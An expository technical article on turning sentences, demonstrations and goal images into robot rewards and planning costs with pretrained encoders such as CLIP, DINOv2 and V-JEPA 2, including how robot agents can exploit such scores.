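# Specifying goals in pretrained latent spaces: vision-language rewards and goal images

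## Goals, rewards and pretrained encoders

Robots and other artificial agents that learn or plan need their goal expressed as a numerical score that improves as the task gets done. Engineers have traditionally written the rule for computing that score by hand for each task. A newer approach uses a neural network pretrained on large collections of images, video or text. A person states the goal as a sentence, a demonstration or a picture, and the network turns it into a vector (a list of numbers). The agent scores well when the vectors for its camera images are close to the goal vector. In some versions, a network judges the robot's behaviour directly instead. Either way, one network can score many tasks for which nobody has written a rule. However, an agent that optimizes the score may get a high one without finishing the task.

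### What it takes to score a drawer

One task in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation problems, is for a robot arm to "open the middle drawer of the cabinet" (*LIBERO-MOR*, 2026). Success is easy to check in a simulator, which tracks where everything is. *LIBERO* (2023) writes the goal of a similar task partly as a logical condition, that the top region of the cabinet is open. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) require the middle drawer to come out at least 54 mm. They separately count "wrong-object failures", in which the robot fails at this and pulls the upper drawer further open instead.

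*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines reinforcement learning as a framework for designing agents that learn from experience to maximize a single number, the reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A planner instead compares candidate sequences of actions by computing where each would lead, then carries out the most promising one. To do this it needs a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

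The success check makes a poor reward by itself. An arm that starts out moving more or less at random will almost never open the middle drawer by 54 mm, so it collects zeros and has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore tend to replace the sparse measure (1 for success, 0 otherwise) with a dense one that also pays for partial progress, as Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a typical example for a drawer standing on a table:

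$$r = 1-\tanh\left(5\,\lVert p_{\text{gripper}}-p_{\text{handle}}\rVert\right) \;+\; 2\times(\text{fraction open})$$

The first part, for reaching, rises towards 1 as the gripper nears the handle (at 10 cm it is about 0.54, if the simulator measures in metres). The second part rises from 0 to 2 as the drawer slides out. Once the drawer starts to move, the first part stays constant, because the two parts could otherwise push the policy in conflicting directions. Opening the drawer past a high threshold, such as 90% of its range, earns a reward of 5.

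This rule is about as simple as such rules get, yet it depends on the positions of the handle and the drawer's joint, which a simulator provides but a camera does not. It also has no term for "middle", so on a cabinet with several drawers, the designer would specify the middle one by choosing which handle to measure.

Rules of this kind can work if enough labour goes into writing them. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated robot tasks, has its own drawer formula, which uses the drawer's distance to its target and the gripper's distance to the drawer. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the benchmark's first rewards were adapted from a rule written for one task, and for some tasks, optimizing them never produced a policy with a high success rate. The second version needed 50 mostly separate functions. With those, a standard learning algorithm reached roughly 90% success on at least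 45 of the tasks.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight driving publications whose researchers described how they designed their rewards. All of them had tuned the reward by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. Booth and colleagues found that rewards made this way can overfit to the learning algorithm used during tuning. They also observed experts judging how good each state and action was in isolation, although the algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards over time. The resulting rewards misstated the task. An agent trained on such a reward may exploit a loophole in it, which DeepMind calls specification gaming. In a post on the problem, DeepMind attributes this behaviour to the task specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

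### Encoders and how CLIP learns

An encoder is a network that turns an image, a video or a text into a vector. That vector is the input's embedding, and the space in which an encoder's embeddings lie is its latent space. Researchers usually compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance between them equals $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so ranking by similarity and ranking by closeness give the same order.

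Much of this work uses CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, that share a latent space. The team collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first tried to train a network to predict the exact words that went with each image, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions.

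For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $a_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The contrastive loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{a_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{a_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{a_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all $N$, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. It started at 0.07 and fell to 0.01 during training (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*). A caption with similarity 0.30 gets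 about twice the weight of one with 0.25 when $\tau$ is 0.07, and about 150 times the weight when $\tau$ is 0.01.

The contrastive loss pushes the embedding of a photograph of an open drawer towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. It leaves many other properties of the embeddings unconstrained, some of which matter for rewards.

The loss depends only on differences between similarities. Adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch doesn't change it, so a cosine of 0.3 has no fixed meaning such as "30% done". CLIP's image and text embeddings also occupy separate regions of the latent space, a separation known as the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that the centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. Mager and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss itself at low temperatures. When they trained two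 encoders with identical starting weights on pairs of altered views of the same handwritten digits, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once. A similarity between an image and a sentence is therefore not on the same scale as a similarity between two images.

A model can also reach a low loss without paying much attention to how words fit together. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) argues that ordinary datasets contain few images that must be told apart despite having similarly worded captions, so a model can match images to captions well while ignoring word order. A model presumably has little need to learn which drawer is open either, because a batch would rarely contain two images of the same cabinet, one with the middle drawer open and one with the top drawer open, each captioned accordingly.

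Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, measured something close to this. They changed one spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and compared CLIP's text embeddings before and after. The average cosine similarity was 0.992, against 0.943 when they changed a colour. This comparison somewhat overstates CLIP's relative sensitivity to colour, because the captions ran to several sentences and a colour change could affect more than one of them. When they cut the captions down to the edited sentence, CLIP's embedding still kept only about half as much information about the relation as a plain word count does, while for colour it kept nearly all. The information is present at the relation word and mostly disappears when the encoder condenses the sentence into one vector. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) examines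 a different failure, in linking attributes to the right objects, and locates the problem in the match between image and text rather than in either embedding alone. Distinguishing "middle" from "top" is not quite the same test as either of these, but it is close enough for the results to be a concern.

### Encoders that never see a caption

Other encoders learn from pictures or video without text. The DINO family trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled this up to 7 billion parameters and put particular effort into dense features, meaning a separate vector for each small patch of the image. Patch vectors record where things are, which a single vector for the whole image may not. However, an encoder trained only on images can't map a sentence into its latent space unless someone aligns a text encoder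 with it afterwards.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting missing parts of its input. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid parts of video clips and trained an encoder and a predictor together to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts, using the sum of absolute differences as the loss. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every input the same embedding. To prevent this, a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the targets, and the loss does not adjust that copy directly. Predicting embeddings instead of pixels lets the network drop unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, which is useful as long as the task does not depend on them. Better prediction in a latent space does not prove that the space keeps the distinctions relevant to reward, as *Latent State Design for World Models under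 Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out.

### Stating the goal and scoring it

A person can give such a system the drawer goal in words, as a demonstration, or as a goal image, which is a picture of the desired end state. Words are easy to provide and leave irrelevant details open, but the network has to connect "middle" to the right part of the scene. A demonstration, such as a video of someone opening the middle drawer, shows how to do it as well as the result. A goal image shows which drawer is meant without language, but it also specifies everything else in the frame, including the position of the arm and any objects on the cabinet.

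The table lists four kinds of score based on these goals. The first three are vision-language reward models when the goal is given in words. The fourth is a cost, so lower is better.

| Score | Usual form of the goal | What it returns for the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-similarity reward | Sentence or demonstration, sometimes a goal image | Similarity, usually the cosine, between the embedding of what the camera shows and the embedding of the goal |
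| Prompted reward model | Question in words | A general vision-language model's answer on whether, or how far, the middle drawer is open |
| Trained reward model | Instruction in words | Success, progress or preference, from a vision-language model further trained on robot data |
| Latent distance cost | Goal image | Distance from the predicted or observed embedding to the embedding of a picture with the drawer open |

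These numbers mean different things even when all of them lie between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues use three reward models that differ in this way. Robometer takes eight frames of an execution and returns the probability of success at the last one. RoboReward-8B grades the execution from 1 to 5, and they rescale its expected grade. LIV returns the similarity between the final frame and the instruction. A flaw in LIV's score may come from the geometry of the latent space, while a flaw in the other two may come from which examples of failure the model saw in training. A finding about one kind of score is therefore weak evidence about another until someone tests both.

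Before pretrained encoders existed, researchers wrote rewards by hand or inferred them from demonstrations, human preferences or examples of success, generally for one task or domain at a time. CLIP made it possible to compare a camera image with an arbitrary sentence, and early systems used that comparison as a reward. The best known is probably the system in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023). Recent models such as RoboReward and Robometer are trained on robot data from many tasks, including failed attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods in their survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*.

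### Features first, the goal afterwards

Most of these methods have two stages. First, an encoder learns features from a large amount of data, without being trained for a particular task. Then someone specifies a goal using the learned features. The hand-written drawer reward doesn't separate these stages, because its designer chose what to measure specifically for the drawer task.

*V-JEPA 2* is a fairly pure example of the split. Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze its weights. They trained a world model on top of it with under 62 hours of robot video and the arm's recorded movements, but no rewards or labels for the task or its success. They specified the goal only at planning time, as an image that the same frozen encoder turned into an embedding. *RoboJEPA* (2026) takes the same approach with a frozen V-JEPA encoder. An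 embedding here is a grid of vectors, 16 by 16 for each frame in *V-JEPA 2*, rather than one vector for the whole image.

This approach is appealing because the encoder can be reused, so a new task needs only one picture or one sentence. But pretraining determines which differences between scenes are large and which are small before any task is specified. If the encoder gives "middle drawer open" and "top drawer open" nearly identical embeddings, a similarity or distance computed from those embeddings will barely separate them. In trained reward models, pretraining doesn't fully fix these differences, since further training on robot data can enlarge a difference that was small in the original features.

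### Two questions and the evidence for them

One question is whether agents exploit these scores. An agent exploits a score when training or planning against it leads the agent to score high without doing the intended task; many papers call this reward hacking. A separate question is whether a goal grounded in pretrained features is more robust than one specified by a hand-written rule or grounded in features from some other kind of training. A pretrained reward could be exploitable and still be better than what a designer would have written.

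A false positive reward is a high score for behaviour that did not do the task, such as a robot opening the top drawer when the task was something else. It becomes exploitation when an agent searching for high scores finds that behaviour. Whether an agent would find it depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard a policy or planner searches for behaviour that scores high. Picking the best of a dozen recorded attempts applies little pressure, and training a policy over many thousands of attempts applies far more. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model needs to be more accurate the more pressure its use puts on it. They also warn about a common test on recordings, which checks whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher than earlier ones, because any score that simply rises with time would pass.

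Training runs give more direct evidence about exploitation, provided the experimenters also have a ground-truth reward that measures real success, from simulator state or human judgement, independently of the tested reward. A run that ends with the middle drawer open shows that the score was good enough for that task and that amount of training. It gives less evidence about the score alone, because the learning algorithm and the control system also contributed to the result. Failures in planning are even harder to interpret, because the world model may have predicted the wrong embedding, or it may have predicted correctly but the wrong drawer was closer to the goal image in latent space.

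The most direct evidence on the second question comes from experiments that change only the encoder. Researchers can use arguments about what a training loss preserves to choose which encoders to try, but not to predict how large the effect will be on a real cabinet.

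## How a sentence or a demonstration becomes a reward

The simplest embedding-similarity reward needs only a frozen encoder and one sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues used such a reward to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, with the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling". Their procedure, VLM-RM, is a good starting point because most other similarity rewards change only a step or two of it.

### From the camera to the learning algorithm

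Before training begins, CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which stays the same throughout. The humanoid then moves about, and the program stores each transition (the state, the action and the next state) without a reward. The simulator renders the states as images, and CLIP's image encoder embeds them in batches of 3,200. Each state $s$ then gets the reward

$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s)=\cos\big(\text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s)),\ \text{CLIP}_L(l)\big),$$

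where $\psi(s)$ is the rendered image, $l$ is the prompt, and the subscripts stand for CLIP's image and language encoders. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the rewarded transitions to update the policy. It treats this number like any other reward, so a designer could replace the hand-written drawer rule with CLIP and leave the algorithm alone.

Rendering also affects the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues recoloured the humanoid and its background because they expected CLIP to work better on images more like its training data. They also fixed the camera in place, because the default camera moved with the humanoid and could make some poses impossible to judge.

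The agent receives this reward at every step and maximizes the sum, so in an episode of 100 steps it does best by reaching the pose early and holding it. Summing can also make a reward look better than it is. CartPole, a standard test in which a cart has to balance a pole, normally ends the episode when the pole falls. The agent then learns to balance the pole from any reward that is always positive, because it collects more reward in longer episodes. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the rule that ends the episode.

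### Goal-baseline regularization

The embedding of an image depends on the background and the lighting as well as on the pose. To reduce the influence of such details, Rocamonde and colleagues add a second sentence that describes the scene in its default state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The regularized reward is

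$$R = 1-\tfrac12\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\text{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on $L$ closest to $s$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At $\alpha=0$ this equals the plain cosine reward. To see what happens at other values, split the distance from $s$ to $g$ into a part along the line, $d_\parallel$, and a part perpendicular to it, $d_\perp$. The formula then becomes

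$$R = 1-\tfrac12\left[d_\parallel^2+(1-\alpha)^2 d_\perp^2\right].$$

Raising $\alpha$ therefore shrinks the penalty for being off the line, and at $\alpha=1$ the penalty is gone.

Suppose $b=(1,0,0)$ and $g=(0,1,0)$, and take two states, $s_1=(0.5,0.5,0.707)$ and $s_2=(0.8,0.6,0)$. The plain reward is the second coordinate, so $s_2$ scores higher, 0.6 against 0.5. The closest points on the line are $(0.5,0.5,0)$ for $s_1$ and $(0.6,0.4,0)$ for $s_2$. Their squared distances to $g$ are 0.5 and 0.72, so at $\alpha=1$ the rewards are 0.75 and 0.64, and $s_1$ scores higher. The table adds a third state that has nothing in common with either sentence.

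| State | Similarity to baseline | Similarity to goal (plain reward) | Reward at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.707)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $s_2=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| $s_3=(0,\,0,\,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The order changes because $s_2$ is closer to the goal sentence than $s_1$ is, but even closer to the baseline. With $\alpha=1$, the reward depends on the image only through $s\cdot g-s\cdot b$, the amount by which the image resembles the goal more than the baseline. This is 0 for $s_1$ and −0.2 for $s_2$. The two states swap places at an $\alpha$ of about 0.28.

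Most of what the projection discards from $s_1$ is its third coordinate, which neither sentence has. If that coordinate reflects the texture of the floor, discarding it helps, because the plain reward was penalizing $s_1$ for something irrelevant. But it could also reflect that the humanoid is kneeling in mid-air, which the human evaluation did not count as kneeling, and then the projection hides a real failure. With the projection, even the third state, which resembles neither sentence, scores as high as $s_1$ and higher than $s_2$.

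The evidence on $\alpha$ is similarly mixed. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the reward against the car's position. The reward had a poor shape with the default drawing, but with realistic textures and strong regularization it rose roughly as the hill does. In CartPole, regularization had little effect. In the humanoid kneeling task, it brought the reward closer to human labels, more so for smaller CLIP models. For three poses that the humanoid had failed to learn, $\alpha=0.2$ made little difference to the trained policies and larger values made them worse. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend tuning $\alpha$, which in practice requires some independent measure of success.

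Regularization also can't restore a distinction that the text encoder has lost. If the baseline is "a cabinet" and the goal is "a cabinet with its middle drawer open", the direction from $b$ to $g$ might mostly represent an open drawer. Garg and Shani's measurements suggest that it would contain little information about the drawer being the middle one.

### Rewarding the change instead of the state

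A year before VLM-RM, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, had tried another way of cancelling irrelevant details. Their framework, ZeST, can compare changes instead of states. The user supplies a picture from before the task and one from after it, such as a closed microwave and an open one, and both can come from the internet. With $\psi$ as the encoder, the score at time $t$ is

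$$\phi_t=\text{sim}\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\ \psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\big),$$

where $X_0$ and $X_t$ are the robot's first and current camera images, and $G_0$ and $G_f$ are the user's before and after pictures. Subtraction should remove much of what stays constant, including the user's kitchen, which may look nothing like the robot's. For image goals, cosine similarity worked best as the measure. Cosine ignores the size of a change, however, so a drawer that has moved slightly could in principle score as high as one that is fully open.

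Sentences did much worse than pictures in this early test. Cui and colleagues had CLIP rank frames from recordings of a simulated kitchen. With internet pictures as goals, an average of 60.7% of the 25 top-ranked frames for each task showed the goal achieved. With text goals, the average was 9.8%, no better than the 11.4% expected from picking frames at random. The researchers warn that the robot's arm often has to be kept out of view, and that the method suits visible changes other than changes in position. For example, it should be better at detecting that a drawer is open than at telling which drawer is open.

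Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the difference to a pair of sentences:

$$r_i=\big(F(s_i)-F(s_0)\big)\cdot\big(L(x)-L(x_0)\big).$$

Here $F$ and $L$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $x$ is an instruction such as "open microwave", and $x_0$ is its opposite, "close microwave". The reward is a dot product, so larger changes give higher rewards. If all embeddings have length 1, $r_i$ equals $s\cdot g-s\cdot b$ minus a constant for the episode, with $x_0$ as the baseline. It then ranks the frames of an episode just as the goal-baseline regularized reward does at $\alpha=1$, provided that the projections fall short of $g$.

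The LAMP experiments included this reward as a comparison. LAMP itself takes its language reward from R3M, a model pretrained on first-person videos of people with descriptions. R3M includes a small network that scores how well a sentence explains the change from the first image to the current one. The network is trained to give higher scores later in a video and to score the right sentence above a wrong one.

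Even so, the scores were noisy. Adeniji and colleagues plotted R3M, the CLIP difference and a video model over an expert's execution, and none rose smoothly. They concluded that training on such a signal directly was unlikely to give stable results. LAMP uses it only in pretraining, to steer exploration, as a small part of a mixed reward:

$$r^{\text{pre}}=0.9\,r^{\text{novelty}}+0.1\,r^{\text{language}}.$$

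The novelty term rewards the agent for reaching situations that its world model predicts poorly. The agent later learns the actual task from a hand-written reward, so a misleading language reward can waste pretraining time but doesn't define success. It isn't entirely clear how much the meaning of the instructions contributed. In one test without the novelty term, pretraining on lines from Shakespeare worked about as well as pretraining on relevant instructions, but with the novelty term, the relevant instructions were much better.

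### Whole videos, late rewards and thresholds

A single frame of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the drawer is opening or closing. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, therefore score a video of the whole episode. They use S3D, a pair of video and text encoders trained on clips of people doing everyday activities. The program records 128 frames, keeps 32 of them, and embeds them together as a single vector $z^v$. The goal embedding $z^d$ comes from a sentence, such as "robot closing green drawer", or from a video of one demonstration. The reward is

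$$r(t)=\begin{cases}0, & t<T\\ z^d\cdot z^v, & t=T,\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the last step.

Giving the reward only at the end makes learning harder, because the agent gets one number for a long series of actions and has to work out which of them mattered. But it also lets the reward depend on the order of events. The reward may also depend on more of the demonstration than the user intended. In one task, the demonstrator opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist. The trained policy copied the twirl, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. This example shows that rewarding similarity to a demonstration also rewards copying its style.

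Sontakke and colleagues also tried CLIP on the last frame alone, with the task described in words, and got no useful training signal. They suggest that CLIP lacks information about motion. But the comparison changed the encoder and its training data as well as the number of frames, and VLM-RM later used single frames successfully for several body poses. The result suggests only that last-frame CLIP was not enough for their manipulation tasks.

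RoboCLIP passes the dot product to the learning algorithm without rescaling it. The paper suggests that the product's small values may have caused instability when a trained policy was switched to the true task reward. RoboCLIP also used the true reward to choose the best version of the policy after training. A user without a simulator would have to make that choice by watching the robot.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, convert similarities into a yes-or-no reward. They compare the current image $o$ with the goal description $l$ and with a set of descriptions $l'$ that includes $l$ and other goals possible in the same environment:

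$$p=\frac{e^{\cos(o,l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'}e^{\cos(o,l')/\tau}},\qquad r=\begin{cases}1, & p>\beta\\0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cosines are between embeddings. CLIP's training uses the same calculation to pick a caption, so the temperature matters here too. If the goal description has similarity 0.30 and the only alternative has 0.25, then $p$ is 0.99 at $\tau=0.01$ and 0.67 at $\tau=0.07$. With a cut-off $\beta$ of 0.9, the agent receives the reward only at the lower temperature.

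The result also depends on the choice of alternatives. If they include "the top drawer is open", an image of the top drawer open should fail the test for the middle drawer, provided the encoder can tell the two apart. If they mention only mugs and plates, an image of any open drawer might pass. The wording of the goal also made a considerable difference. For the task of opening an app on a phone, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" produced better policies than "Open [TASK]". Baumli and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP's training captions are more often descriptions of a state than commands.

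A threshold keeps small fluctuations in the raw cosine out of the reward, but the agent then gets no reward for partial progress. Raising $\beta$ reduces false positives but misses more real successes. In this system a reward of 1 also ends the episode, so a false positive gives the agent the full reward for a failed attempt and stops it from continuing.

### Prompted and trained reward models

Liang and colleagues count RoboCLIP and VLM-RM among the forerunners of today's trained reward models. The newer designs still use several ideas from the early similarity rewards, such as using the first frame as a reference and contrasting the instruction with wrong ones.

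Generative Value Learning (GVL) uses a general vision-language model to judge a robot's progress in words and numbers. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) give Gemini 1.5 Pro a task description and 30 frames from a recorded video, and ask what percentage of the task is complete at each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot succeeded. They therefore shuffle all the frames except the first, which the model needs as a reference because many videos would look just as plausible backwards. In the prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, they also ask for a negative percentage if the robot is further from the goal than when it started. GVL needs no training, though adding example videos with correct percentages to the prompt improves it. Asking about one frame at a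 time did not work. On one robot dataset, the resulting values had a correlation of −0.08 with the true order of the frames, compared with 0.74 for GVL.

Ma and colleagues used the differences between GVL's percentages to train policies to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to an action if the estimated completion rose after it. This helped on four of seven real tasks. On opening a drawer, success fell from 6 in 10 attempts to 4 in 10, which they attribute to an overhead camera that didn't show the drawer's progress clearly enough. Other prompted reward models get their number differently. TOPReward, for instance, uses the log-probability that a model assigns to the answer "true" when prompted to judge whether the robot's behaviour completes the task.

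*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to grade, from an instruction and a video of the full episode, how far the robot had got by the end. The grades run from 1 to 5, and the training set contains 45,000 graded episodes. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues put much of their work into making failures out of them. One method keeps the video and replaces the instruction with one that the robot did not carry out, or only nearly did. For example, a video of the middle drawer opening could become a failed attempt to open the top one. The other method cuts a successful video short to show partial progress. Lee and colleagues chose grades over a yes-or-no answer because, in an experiment on three simulated tasks, policies learned considerably faster from a model trained to predict progress than from one trained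 to predict success. Using five levels of progress instead of a continuous scale made little difference to learning, and people can label five levels more consistently.

Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success for every frame of a video, and it can also compare two videos to determine which shows the task done better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, built it on Qwen3-VL, a general model with 4 billion parameters. Each estimate uses only the current and earlier frames, so the model can reward a robot while it is still working. The training loss adds separate losses for progress, success and preference. In an expert demonstration with $T$ frames, the target progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$. Training on these targets alone would encourage the model to treat elapsed time as progress, the same shortcut that Ma and colleagues shuffled their frames to prevent.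 The training data therefore include videos that run partly backwards, with falling targets, and videos of the wrong task, with a target of zero throughout. Failed attempts have no obvious progress labels, so they are used only in comparisons with better attempts at the same task.

The comparisons seem to account for much of Robometer's advantage. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how well scores from different versions of the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in recordings from settings it had not seen (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Training on progress and success alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and then adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 for all three versions, so a test of time order alone would have shown almost none of the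 improvement.

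## How a goal image becomes a cost for a planner or a policy

When the goal is a picture, a single image encoder can embed both the picture and the agent's camera images. The score can then be a plain distance, with no modality gap between text and images to distort it. Let $z$ be the embedding of the current camera image and $z_g$ the embedding of the goal image. The simplest reward is the negative distance,

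$$r=-\lVert z-z_g\rVert,$$

which rises towards 0 as the two embeddings get closer. A planner can use the distance itself as a cost to reduce.

### Thresholds and changes in distance

A designer can also turn the distance into a yes-or-no reward, as Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) do in *Imagine Beyond!*:

$$r=\mathbb{1}\big[\lVert z-z_g\rVert<\delta\big],$$

which is 1 within a distance $\delta$ of the goal and 0 everywhere else. Their encoder is part of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress an image into a short vector from which a second network can reconstruct it. It learns from the agent's own camera images during exploration, so its features are not pretrained. During training the agent practises on target vectors sampled at random from the latent space, and nobody has to supply a picture.

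The threshold $\delta$ determines which states count as finished. If it is large, the agent may get the full reward with the drawer half open, or with the wrong drawer open. If it is small, a shadow across the cabinet could disqualify a real success. Choosing $\delta$ is hard because latent distances have no physical unit. The same $\delta$ might allow an error of one centimetre near one goal and ten centimetres near another. Castanet and colleagues measure success separately, by applying a threshold to the true state, which the agent never sees.

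Another option is to reward the reduction in distance. If $d_t$ is the distance to the goal at time $t$, the reward for the next step is $d_t-d_{t+1}$. If the distance goes from 10 to 7, then to 8, then to 3, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7, the net reduction in distance. The detour through 8 doesn't change the total, whereas a negative-distance reward would penalize every step spent far from the goal. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They point out that, with discounting, it equals a scaled-down negative-distance reward plus a term that encourages progress without changing which policy is best.

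### Planning with a world model

A policy learns from the distances it has experienced, but a planner has to estimate distances for actions that the robot has not yet taken. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, do this with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, which turns each image into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors. They train a world model on recorded movements to predict the next grid from recent grids and actions. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner that Assran and colleagues built on V-JEPA 2, works in much the same way. At each decision, both systems follow this procedure:

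1. Encode the current camera image as $z_0$ and the goal image as $z_g$.
2. Sample a number of action sequences, each $T$ steps long, from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
3. For each sequence, apply the world model repeatedly, feeding its own predictions back in, until it gives a final predicted embedding $\hat z_T$.
4. Compute the latent distance cost between $\hat z_T$ and $z_g$.
5. Keep the few sequences with the lowest cost, and move the mean and spread of the Gaussian to match them.
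6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, so that the samples concentrate around low-cost actions.
7. Execute the first action of the resulting plan (DINO-WM may execute several), take a new camera image and start again.

Steps 2 to 6 are the cross-entropy method. Replanning after every action or two, known as model predictive control, lets the robot correct earlier mistakes. In one DINO-WM test, an agent had to get from one room to another through a door. It succeeded in 74% of attempts when it carried out a whole plan without looking again, and in 96% when it replanned.

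The two systems use slightly different costs:

$$C_{\text{DINO-WM}}=\lVert \hat z_T-z_g\rVert^2,\qquad C_{\text{V-JEPA 2-AC}}=\lVert \hat z_T-z_g\rVert_1.$$

The left-hand cost sums squared differences, and the right-hand cost sums absolute differences. Suppose one prediction is wrong by 1 in four places and another is wrong by 4 in one place. The absolute cost is 4 for both, but the squared cost is 4 for the first and 16 for the second. Squaring therefore penalizes a large local error, such as an object in the wrong place, more than small errors across the image that add up to the same total.

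*Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (Chahe, Cai and Zhou, 2026) uses a cosine cost for a driving robot. It averages the patch vectors before comparing them, which discards much of the information about where things are in the image.

| System | Encoder | Cost on the final prediction | Reported search settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | DINOv2, 14 × 14 patches | Squared distance | 100 sequences, 10 rounds, 53 seconds per plan |
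| V-JEPA 2-AC | V-JEPA 2, 16 × 16 patches | Sum of absolute differences | 800 sequences, 10 rounds, one step ahead, 16 seconds per action |
| Chahe and colleagues | DINOv2 or DINOv3, patches averaged | 1 minus cosine similarity | Six steps ahead on recordings, eight on the robot |

V-JEPA 2-AC thus evaluates 8,000 candidates for every action. This is a fair amount of optimization pressure, and a candidate can win either because it leads to the goal or because the world model mispredicts its outcome. Assran and colleagues limit each action to a movement of about 13 cm because larger movements are rare in the training data and the model's predictions for them are less reliable.

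The cross-entropy method uses the cost only to rank candidate action sequences, so doubling every cost or taking its square root would leave the plan unchanged. Chahe and colleagues argue that the cost must therefore be higher for sequences that stray further from a good route. An ordinary prediction loss doesn't guarantee this, so they add a training stage in which they disturb recorded action sequences by different amounts and penalize the world model whenever a more disturbed sequence gets too low a cost. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order, because the algorithm adds rewards over time.

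### What the planners achieved

In simulation, DINO-WM reached the goal in 90% to 98% of attempts on four tasks. Push-T, in which a small pusher must slide a T-shaped block into position, was probably the hardest to plan. Success depended heavily on the world model. With the same encoder and cost, success on Push-T rose from 8% when the world model was trained on 200 trajectories to 92% when it was trained on 18,500. Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate decoder that turns predicted embeddings back into images, so a person can check what the world model predicted.

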